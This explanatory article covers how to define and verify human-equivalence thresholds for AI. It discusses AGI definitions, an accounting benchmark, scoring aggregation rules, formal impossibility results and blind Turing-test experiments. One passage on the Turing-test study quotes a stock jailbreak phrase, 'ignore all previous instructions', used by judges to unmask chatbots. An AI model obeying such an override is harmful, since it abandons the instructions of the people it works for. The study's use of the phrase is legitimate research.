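# Human-equivalence thresholds for AI problem-solving, and how to verify them

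## What a human-equivalence threshold is

A human-equivalence threshold is a level of artificial intelligence (AI) ability defined by comparison with people. A system reaches it when it solves problems well enough that its work passes for a person's, scores as high as a person's, or could replace a person's. It is one kind of capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability that people set in advance and that should change what somebody does once a system reaches it. For example, "can do what a competent accountant does" is a human-equivalence threshold, while "can write a working exploit" (code that uses a flaw in a program to break into it) is a capability threshold that involves no comparison with people.

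People set these levels for practical reasons. An AI developer may promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level. Forecasters who predict a date need a condition that settles whether they were right. Companies have also written such a level into a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), follows one from 2019 to its apparent end in April 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI at or above human level across most cognitive tasks. In all these cases, somebody eventually has to judge whether a system has reached the level, and "as good as a human" describes that level poorly because it can mean at least three things.

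### Indistinguishable, equal, able to replace

A system is indistinguishable from people if judges who see its behaviour or work can do no better than chance at telling it from a person's. It is equal to people if it does as well as a specified group of them on specified tasks under specified conditions. It can replace a person if an employer could give it that person's job and get work of the same standard with no more supervision. These claims require different evidence, and a system can meet one but not another.

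One example is an accountant's month-end close. In the days after a month ends, the accountant checks the company's ledger against its bank statements and bills, records costs not yet invoiced, explains why spending differed from the budget, and finalizes the month's figures. Mistakes carry over into the next month.

By one measure, AI matched accountants in 2023. OpenAI's model GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams and passed them all, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT4 Passes the CPA Exam, But It's Not Yet an Accountant* (2023). About half of the people who take one of these, the Certified Public Accountant (CPA) exam, fail it. The comparison covered only the exams, not the rest of an accountant's work. Examiners can leave most of a job out of an exam because a person who answers the questions well has usually learned the rest too, such as how to open the right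 file or notice a missing invoice. Nobody can assume that of a language model, and Bloomberg Government's *CFA, CPA Exams Prove Valuable Skills* (2025) raised the question of what a pass signals to the profession now that models can also pass.

Much stronger models still fall short on the month-end close itself. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), 42 accounting experts helped to build ten fictional companies, each frozen at a month-end, with 160 tasks of the kind a bookkeeper or staff accountant does. The experts solved every task themselves and wrote a marking scheme of yes-or-no criteria, about 14 per task. The best of nine models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Each model attempted each task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully correct on all eight attempts. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model ever produced a fully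 correct answer. Benchek and colleagues conclude that an agent with this record "cannot yet close the books unsupervised".

That conclusion seems right, though the percentages need careful interpretation. The researchers deliberately chose companies whose tasks three leading models did badly on, so the scores reflect the hard parts of the month. Full marks also require an expert's ideal answer, which a working accountant in a hurry might not produce either.

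An earlier test did compare models with a human accountant. Penrose Labs, a New York research team, had models close a real software company's books over a year of data and checked their balances against a CPA's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models were typically within 1% of the CPA's figures after the first month, but the results grew worse as the months passed. The test used 2025 models, but the pattern still matters for claims that a model can replace someone, because near-equality over one month did not carry over to a year.

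An answer can also be indistinguishable from a human's without being competent. In a worked example from Benchek and colleagues, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm had recorded costs it paid on its clients' behalf. The model's reply matched the balances to the cent and recommended relabelling three transactions worth $2,950. A finance manager could easily take it for a colleague's note. But it missed the error the experts had built the task around, which was that the firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an asset. The reply met 11 of the 24 criteria. This was not a blind test, since nobody had to guess who wrote the reply, but it shows how a fluent answer could get past a judge who does not redo the sums.

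### From the imitation game to OpenAI's Charter

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of indistinguishability in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, and thought that settling it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes. Like a modern threshold, this prediction specifies a kind of judge, a time limit and a pass mark, although judges who are right 70% of the time are still doing better than chance.

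Turing saw that the game's main weakness is that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet lose because it differs greatly from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play well. Success in the game is therefore much more informative than failure. One of his sample exchanges illustrates this, whether or not he intended it to. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A person might plausibly answer this way, although the error would be a fault in bookkeeping. A machine that did the month-end close perfectly in four minutes would immediately be recognised as a machine.

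The phrase "artificial general intelligence" entered the literature with a different meaning in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which discussed arms races. Gubrud wanted a term for machines that could run a war economy without people. He defined it as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they "can be used to replace human brains in tasks", from running a mine to planning a battle. He also doubted that real systems would ever match the human level exactly, and expected them to develop in unexpected forms and bypass it.

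Few people noticed the term at the time. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as the title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Legg is an author of that paper, which Google DeepMind published.

Meanwhile, the informal standard kept changing. Deni Ellis Béchard recounts in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) that chess served as a stand-in for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and counted for less afterwards. He cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" whenever a machine crosses it. This is a good reason to write a threshold down before anyone tests for it. Doing so guards against sceptics who want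 to tighten the standard and against companies eager to announce success, which have as much reason to loosen it.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's definition, this one is about replacing humans, but it requires more than parity and measures the work by its economic value. The Charter also commits OpenAI to act on the threshold. If another project that shared its values and concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

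OpenAI itself has not always used this wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans" instead, and in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the mission without defining AGI.

### The vocabulary of AI testing

The systems at issue in 2026 are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These programs are trained on large amounts of text and can also operate other software. Researchers usually test them on a **benchmark**, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as the 160 accounting tasks. A benchmark loses much of its value if its questions or answers are in a model's training data, because a high score may then reflect memory. To avoid this problem, known as contamination, Benchek and colleagues kept their 160 tasks private and invented the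 companies.

Comparing an AI's score with human performance requires a **human baseline**, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. Because they want to measure general intelligence, they would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The baseline has to fit the claim being tested, so such a sample would be of little use for the month-end close, which most adults have never done.

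A language model produces text, so to open a spreadsheet or post an entry, it needs a **harness**, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with what the harness adds to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. To measure the harness's effect, Benchek and colleagues ran eight models in both a plain harness and one designed to mirror the infrastructure of Ramp, their partner in the project. The average score rose by only 1.2 percentage points, but one model, Grok 4.5, gained 7.5.

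**Elicitation** is testers' effort to get a model's best performance: better instructions, worked examples, more attempts, more computing. It contributed to the 2023 exam result, because the researchers gave GPT-4 ten worked examples in its instructions. Spending can matter much more. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a spending cap of $1 per accounting task, and 55.2% with a cap of $50. An evaluator who stopped at $1 would have badly underestimated its bookkeeping ability. Muse Spark 1.1, which costs far less to run, gained only 4.7 points over the same range, so testing at a single low budget can also rank two models in the wrong order.

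AI systems tend to have a **jagged profile**, with abilities far above the human level in some areas and below it in others, and an average score hides these differences. Burnell and colleagues therefore divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose reporting the share of the human sample that a system outperforms on each one. They expect a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real situations.

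The same unevenness appears within a single occupation. When Benchek and colleagues classified 74 poor attempts by the three best models, none failed because the model mishandled the software, while reasoning errors caused 59% to 79% of each model's failures. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A human trainee who could search the files that well would probably have known to look for the donor's signature, and a supervisor used to human trainees would not think to check whether the model had.

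### Why a narrow threshold is easier to verify

To test whether a model has crossed the threshold of writing a working exploit, an evaluator runs the code against the target. One success, repeated to rule out luck, proves the ability, and the evaluator does not need to know how well people do at the same task. Proving that a model *cannot* write a working exploit is much harder, because better elicitation may overturn the result.

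Human-equivalence is hard to establish because the claim covers an open-ended set of tasks, and any test samples only a few of them. Even the narrow accounting benchmark leaves out tax, audit and the accounts of groups of companies. It also leaves out all tasks that call for asking someone a question, which Benchek and colleagues acknowledge staff accountants do constantly. The gaps are wider for general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues find too few good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's ability to monitor its own thinking). They would want further scrutiny even of a system that outscored 99% of people on all ten faculties, since no practical sample of people captures the full range of what humans can do. A failure is easier to interpret, because in their view a clear lag on any one faculty would show that the system does not match the generality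 of human intelligence.

Choosing whom to compare the AI with is also difficult. Someone testing an exploit can keep the target software fixed, but "human level" refers to a population whose members differ enormously, so the verdict depends on which of them the evaluator picks. A system might beat the median adult, who cannot close a company's books at all, but lose to a second-year bookkeeper. Choosing only qualified accountants reduces the variation, but accountants still differ in skill, and the same accountant does better with more time or better software. Burnell and colleagues note that the same AI system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a complex task. The evaluator is therefore comparing two distributions, and has to decide beforehand which people to compare with and how large a difference still counts as equal.

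## Writing the threshold so that it can be checked

Suppose a contract promises a bonus once an AI system is "as good as a human at solving problems". Two testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either making a mistake, for instance if one counted its first attempt and the other its best of eight. The wording doesn't specify which people to compare the system with, which tasks to set, how much each task should count, what tools and time to allow, or how often the system must succeed. It also gives no rule for judging a system that excels in one area and fails in another.

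Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, treats such gaps as a logical fault. He writes a claim of general intelligence as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). A is the system, T is the set of tasks it might face, and μ describes how often each comes up. Π is the scoring rule, and B is the budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tool use. If a claim leaves these open, Majumdar considers it undefined, which is worse than false because no evidence could count against it. He also rejects "human-level" as a definition, since people differ so much and nobody has agreed on the tasks for comparing them. A written threshold can avoid that objection by naming one group of people and stating how far below them a system may score.

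### A finished example

Here is a threshold for the accountant's month-end close, with invented numbers:

> The system meets the threshold if testers can be 95% confident that its success rate on month-end tasks is less than 10 percentage points below that of staff accountants, and its measured success rate in each of five areas is no more than 20 points below theirs.

The testers also need the following terms, which the parties agree before anyone runs the system.

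| What the loose sentence omits | What the example fixes |
|---|---|
| People | 60 staff accountants with two to five years' experience at companies of under 100 employees, each doing five tasks |
| Tasks | 300 new tasks, which an outside firm draws at random from company files that neither the accountants nor the model's developer has seen |
| Weights | Bank reconciliation 30%, costs not yet invoiced 20%, misbooked entries 20%, budget differences 15%, final statements 15%, following a survey of accountants' hours; the number of tasks in each area matches its weight |
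| Tools and time | The same ledger, files, spreadsheet and web search for both; no help from other people; four hours per task; $50 of computing per task for the system |
| Success on a task | No error above $500 and no error from an agreed list of serious ones; two accountants mark the work without knowing who did it, and a third settles disagreements |
| Attempts | The first one only; unfinished work counts as a failure |
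| System | One named model version in one harness, with no changes after testing starts |

The 10 points are the equivalence margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as equal. The threshold needs a margin because a test on a sample of tasks can never show that two success rates are exactly the same. The size of the margin largely determines how many tasks the test needs. If the accountants succeed on 80% of tasks and the system is truly as good, 300 tasks give it about a nine-in-ten chance of passing. With a margin of 5 points, the same chance would take about 1,100 tasks. Both figures assume that the tasks are independent. In practice, five tasks by one accountant tend to go well or badly together, so the test would need somewhat more tasks.

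A system that passed would have matched a particular group on tasks of up to four hours. Passing would not show that it could keep a company's books for a year, or handle the part of the job that involves asking colleagues questions. It is reasonable to accept those limits in exchange for a verdict that a second tester could reproduce. None of the well-known published definitions is as specific as this threshold.

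### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023, is the best-known scale. It rates a system's performance separately from its generality, the range of tasks on which it performs at that level. A "competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. DeepMind's AlphaGo is a "virtuoso" system, but only at playing Go. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, "emerging", according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

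Percentiles give a pass mark and at least the outline of a reference group, but they leave open who counts as skilled. For the month-end close, "skilled" could include everyone who has ever kept a ledger or only people with a professional qualification, and the 50th percentile of the second group would be much harder to reach.

The scale defines the tasks even more loosely. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives the requirement for a general system as a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills, while *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* gives it as "most tasks". A system that beats the median accountant on 60% of an accountant's tasks satisfies the second wording, but an employer who needs the whole job done would not accept it as a replacement. The version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist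 AI* also has a "broad" column between narrow and general, for systems that the original two categories describe poorly.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates the scale highly for making generality explicit and for grading autonomy separately. It objects that the step from percentiles to levels needs further specification and that no set procedure governs later changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Those choices and certification also remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the scale. DeepMind's researchers seem to accept part of this criticism, since Burnell and colleagues say existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

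Other definitions set the human standard at widely different levels. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a sample, including one that requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence and another that requires a system to beat "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities by which test scores rise and fall together across people. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's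 GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

Two testers may not give a system the same ten marks, though anyone can add them up. The definition consists of task descriptions with a few examples, and people grade by hand using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders' estimates to differ. They have good reason not to fix the questions, since developers can train a model on a fixed set. But a contract that used the definition would also have to name a grader.

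The harness is another source of disagreement. One memory task from Hendrycks and colleagues asks a system to "format the Balance Sheet to match the new standard discussed this week". A model that retains nothing between conversations fails on its own, but might pass if its harness saved notes and fed them back. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds of this kind "capability contortions", giving very long inputs and external search as examples. They argue that these workarounds hide a missing ability and break down on work that takes days or weeks. An employer who only wants the balance sheet in the right format may not care. Up to ten of the hundred points depend on whether such workarounds count.

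The "well-educated adult" standard is also more demanding than the phrase suggests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from having a college degree, and many graduates would presumably score lower.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they concede that other weights could be reasonable. If storing long-term memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. If testers left that ability out, the score would rise to 63%. A theory about which abilities go together in people does not determine how much a machine's hearing should count relative to its memory. For a job, the hours that people spend on each area at least give the weights some basis, although an hour spent on final statements may matter more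 to the company than an hour spent matching bank transactions.

### When strength in one area pays for weakness in another

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging itself, because any ordinary average lets a system make up for a disastrous result in one area with excellent results elsewhere. Two invented systems, tested against the accounting threshold, show how much this matters.

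| Area and weight | Accountants | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation, 30% | 80% | 95% | 78% |
| Costs not yet invoiced, 20% | 80% | 90% | 78% |
| Misbooked entries, 20% | 80% | 90% | 78% |
| Budget differences, 15% | 80% | 85% | 78% |
| Final statements, 15% | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| **Weighted average** | **80%** | **83%** | **78%** |
| **Weakest area** | **80%** | **40%** | **78%** |

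On the average alone, both systems pass. System X does better than the accountants, and System Y does only slightly worse. Under the rule about the weakest area, System Y still passes, but System X fails because it is 40 points behind on final statements.

Several rules lie between these two. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. The weighted form is (Σ wᵢsᵢᵖ)^(1/p), where sᵢ is the score in an area and wᵢ its weight. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies scores together instead of adding them. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to low scores. As p falls without limit, only the weakest score matters. System X gets 83% at p = 1, 80% at p = 0, 76% at p = −1 and 40% in the limit. Its result falls only a little at p = 0 and p = −1, even though it gets most final statements wrong,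 because that area carries only 15% of the weight.

The geometric and harmonic means are very sensitive to a zero, however. Fourati applies the family to the ten marks from Hendrycks and colleagues and finds that GPT-5 falls from 58% on the ordinary average (one point above the published total) to 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. His preferred summary, the mean over all values of p from −1 to 1, is 24%, against 7% for GPT-4. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on how tiny. With 1% in place of the zero, GPT-5's published marks give a geometric mean of about 39%. Fourati also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% rather than zero on storing memories. This raises the ordinary average by only three points but the geometric mean to about 54%. He points out that 24%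 is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a hard abstract-reasoning benchmark, but percentages on unrelated scales can agree by coincidence.

A minimum score in every area seems right for a claim that a system can replace somebody. The person being replaced does the whole close, and flawless bank reconciliations do not make up for wrong final statements. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the general point. They say that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

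A strict minimum can still demand more than human equivalence. If skill in the five areas were unrelated, only one accountant in 32 would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but the typical accountant still has a weak area. A strict minimum also makes the verdict depend on the areas with the fewest tasks. Only 45 of the 300 tasks cover final statements, so luck alone would put two equal performers 8 points or more apart in about a third of tests. The example therefore allows a shortfall of 20 points in a single area but only 10 overall.

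Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, uses both kinds of rule. Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as autonomy, planning and memory, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean. But to reach a level, the system must meet separate numeric thresholds. For "Full AGI" these include 0.90 for autonomy, generality and planning, 0.85 for memory, and 0.60 for self-revision (the ability to improve itself). *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) describes a stricter related scale. It takes a system's worst result on any set of tests within a family of abilities, and requires a pass in every family.

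The decimals are less exact than they look, because testers must first decide what 0 and 1 stand for. Chojecki suggests a well-tuned language model for the bottom of an axis and an expert team or the ceiling of a test for the top. Suppose a system has a raw score of 80 and the bottom is 50. If the top is 83, the system scores 0.91 on the axis and passes a gate of 0.90, but if the top is 100, it scores 0.60 and fails. Testers have to publish both values and keep them fixed for a period, which stops anyone from adjusting them after seeing the results, but two independent testers could still choose different values. Full AGI also requires "human-pro parity across all task families", and Chojecki does not say which professionals he means. The system must also keep improving itself at a set rate, so the standard is not purely a comparison with people, and a first-rate accountant whose methods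 never changed would not meet it.

### Economic value, speed of learning and descriptions in words

OpenAI's Charter describes systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Economists already measure work, but "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. If three occupations in an economy pay $40 billion in wages between them and the only other one pays $60 billion, a system that outperforms people in the first three has surpassed them in most occupations but in only 40% of work by value. When a machine can do some work cheaply, the price of that work falls and it becomes a smaller part of the economy, so a system might meet the threshold one year and miss it the next without getting any worse. Using the wages and occupations of a particular year would solve this, but the parties would still have to decide whether physical work counts and whether "outperform"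 refers to the average worker or the best.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a different measure, whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. An auditor could check that figure, unlike the Charter's criterion, but it is weak evidence of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the measure, pointing out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. By this standard, a bookkeeper who masters an unfamiliar ledger after two worked examples shows more intelligence than a program that needs two million. The definition exposes a weakness in thresholds based on test scores, which a system can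 meet through practice. But it is hard to apply to a language model, because outsiders seldom know what was in the training data and Chollet's formal version relies on a measure of complexity that nobody can compute exactly. It also sets no pass mark based on human performance. A usable threshold could adopt part of the idea, for example by requiring a system to match the accountants' success rate on a newly invented ledger after the same ten practice entries.

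The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published a beta scale that describes five levels of AI problem-solving in words. At level 1, a system solves structured problems stated in precise technical terms, as on a typical standardized exam. At level 2, problems are stated in the field's usual abstractions, and the system can work out how a situation might change over time. Level 3 covers problems stated in everyday language, such as word problems. At level 4, the system must notice for itself, in a complex social setting, that there is a problem to solve. Level 5 adds unstructured problems that span several fields and affect one another.

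This captures the ability to notice a problem, which is much of a professional's skill and which the numeric scales tend to miss. In the accounting benchmark from Benchek and colleagues, the law firm's contractor fees were such a problem, because nothing in the ledger labelled them as an error. To work as a threshold, the scale would still need a pass rate, a reference group and a rule for mixed results. In the period of ChatGPT 4o, for example, the OECD itself placed language models at level 3 for handling everyday language but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they can solve. A tester who had to give a single number would again have to choose between an average and a minimum.

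### Questions that have to be settled

People who run forecasting contests cannot leave such choices open, because somebody must eventually declare which forecasts were right. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when a "weakly general AI" will become publicly known, and sets four conditions that a single system must meet:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots.
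- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions, which test common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

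This is a weakest-area rule, with pass marks that do not depend on anyone's idea of intelligence. Other parts of it are out of date. The condition about training data made sense when researchers assembled their data by hand, but a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders cannot count them. The conditions also require tests that laboratories have little reason to run, so a system could have all four abilities while the question stays open because nobody has tested it on a 1984 video game.

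The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, avoids tests that go out of date by asking its panel to judge. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the event to forecast is that most panellists agree that AGI exists. The definition they judge against requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Asking the panel always yields an answer and can account for unforeseen evidence, but it measures what the panel believes, which may depend on who sits on it. Turing wanted to avoid this kind of poll, and it works better for a contest than for a contract, because the parties to a contract would fight over who gets to vote.

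### Formal limits on certification

Some researchers argue that certification has limits even when every term is fixed. Majumdar shows that if a system must succeed on at least 90% of tasks, and there is a task it always fails, then it will no longer pass if that task becomes common enough. He says that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can have this effect, but his proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate, which is 10% here. How much change a system can absorb depends on the margin by which it passed. A system that fails 2% of tasks can still pass after about 8% of the mix is replaced with tasks it fails. For a system that fails 9.9%, the limit is about 0.1%. So a narrow pass on one company's accounts is poor evidence that the system would pass on the accounts of a company whose accounts look different.

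Majumdar also argues that no computer program can take the description of any possible system and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI in his sense. His argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can settle any non-trivial question about what programs do for all possible programs. These requirements are far stricter than those of a practical test, in which a tester examines one system and accepts a stated risk of error. For example, if a system always fails a kind of task that makes up 10% of a job, a random sample of 50 tasks will include none of that kind in only about 1 in 200 tests.

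Rice's theorem also probably does not cover the systems Majumdar defines, which must work within a fixed budget. If there are finitely many tasks and every run ends when the budget runs out, a tester could in principle run them all. His argument is more persuasive against a certificate meant to hold for every possible mix of work, because no finite set of tasks could support such a certificate.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that, under strict definitions, no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know". A system is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. A human-level reasoner has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

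The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Turing. Suppose the system must answer whether computer programs always stop. Somebody writes a program, G, that queries the system about G itself. If the system answers that G always stops, G runs forever. If it gives any other answer, G stops at once. An accurate system therefore cannot answer that G always stops, because G would then run forever. Since the system never gives that answer, G does stop. Anyone who assumes the system is accurate can thus prove that G always stops, which is an answer the system can never give. Retraining the system to recognize G does not help, because somebody can write a new program about the retrained system.

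This simple version assumes that the system always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan remove both assumptions in the full proof and extend the result to planning, where a system must find a series of moves that reaches a goal or show that none exists. They also cover problems with a time limit. For any limit, they construct a program that will still be running when time is up. People can prove this in a few lines, but the system needs almost the whole period to determine it.

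Much of the argument depends on trust, because the human proof assumes that the system is accurate and fails if it is not. The demand for parity on every instance is just as important. A system that solved every problem an accountant ever met would still miss this standard if it failed one purpose-built puzzle. Every accountant would miss it too, because each fails at something that another person has solved. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result concerns the worst case, that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions may avoid the conflict. Letting the system give probabilities within 25 percentage points of the truth does not avoid it.

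The theorem does not apply to the accounting threshold, because that threshold compares success rates on a sample and allows both the accountants and the system to make mistakes. The theorem does rule out a system that is never wrong, that staff may rely on as never wrong, and that can solve every problem a person can, so no supplier could meet a buyer's request for one.

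## Blind tests in which judges compare the AI with people

In a blind test, judges compare an AI's conversation or work with a person's without knowing which is which. The evaluator needs no marking scheme because the judges use their own standards. The result therefore depends heavily on the question they answer. In the classic version, judges decide which participant is human, while in recent tests of office work they decide whose work is better.

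### The imitation game, short and long

Turing adapted his game from a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this comparison is his criterion, and that the figure of 70% correct identifications after five minutes belongs to a separate prediction. The criterion includes a human baseline, because the machine has to mislead the interrogator as often as the man did.

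Most researchers now leave out the guessing about gender. The judge chats with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and says which one is the human when time runs out. Over many games, the researchers measure how often judges chose the machine. Judges guessing at random would choose it about 50% of the time.

A simpler version gives the judge only one partner. *Who are you?* describes a two-minute online game with more than 1.5 million players, who guessed correctly in 68% of all games but only 60% of games against a bot. Such figures are hard to interpret because a player who assumes every partner is a person will be wrong about every bot without having examined any. Putting a person and a machine side by side removes that problem.

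*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this side-by-side kind. The peer-reviewed account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer version of the experiment. For the original, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as a judge's human partner. The judge had five minutes to question the human and the AI on a split screen, and a typical game contained only eight messages.

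The researchers gave some models a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Other models were told only to seem human and given some background, such as recent news. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognize a weak imitation. The table gives the share of games in which judges chose the machine as the human.

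| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

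Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person 73% of the time. The 15-minute version used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so only Llama 3.1 and ELIZA can be compared directly across the five-minute and 15-minute games. Llama's score among online participants fell from 65% to 56% in the longer games, where judges still could not pick it out. The drop could easily be chance, but judges also did better against Llama in the longer conversations within the five-minute games.

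Judges who knew more about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than others. Tactics may matter more. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or used a common "jailbreak", such as telling their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen cannot tell whether these tactics helped or whether better judges happened to choose them. They suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback, any of which could make the test harder for the AI.

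Other researchers have changed the format or the language. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read group discussions instead of taking part, and identified the human ones 61% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in a three-party test in Finnish, which 36 participants completed in May 2026.

### A bet on a two-hour version

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records a wager on a far more demanding version of the test. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to a foundation associated with the winner. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

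A committee of three runs the test. Each man either sits on it or names someone who will, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Every judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews in one trial. The computer and the foils may all invent a life story.

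At the end, each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the foils.

This is a much better test than five minutes of chat with a stranger because it is longer and the judges can be chosen. Its weakness is the small number of judges. If they could not tell the computer from the foils, and each ranked the four at random and labelled the lowest a machine, the computer would pass a trial only about 56% of the time. Kurzweil's rules require at least three trials in a session, but they do not specify how many the computer must pass, and they leave the detailed procedures to the committee.

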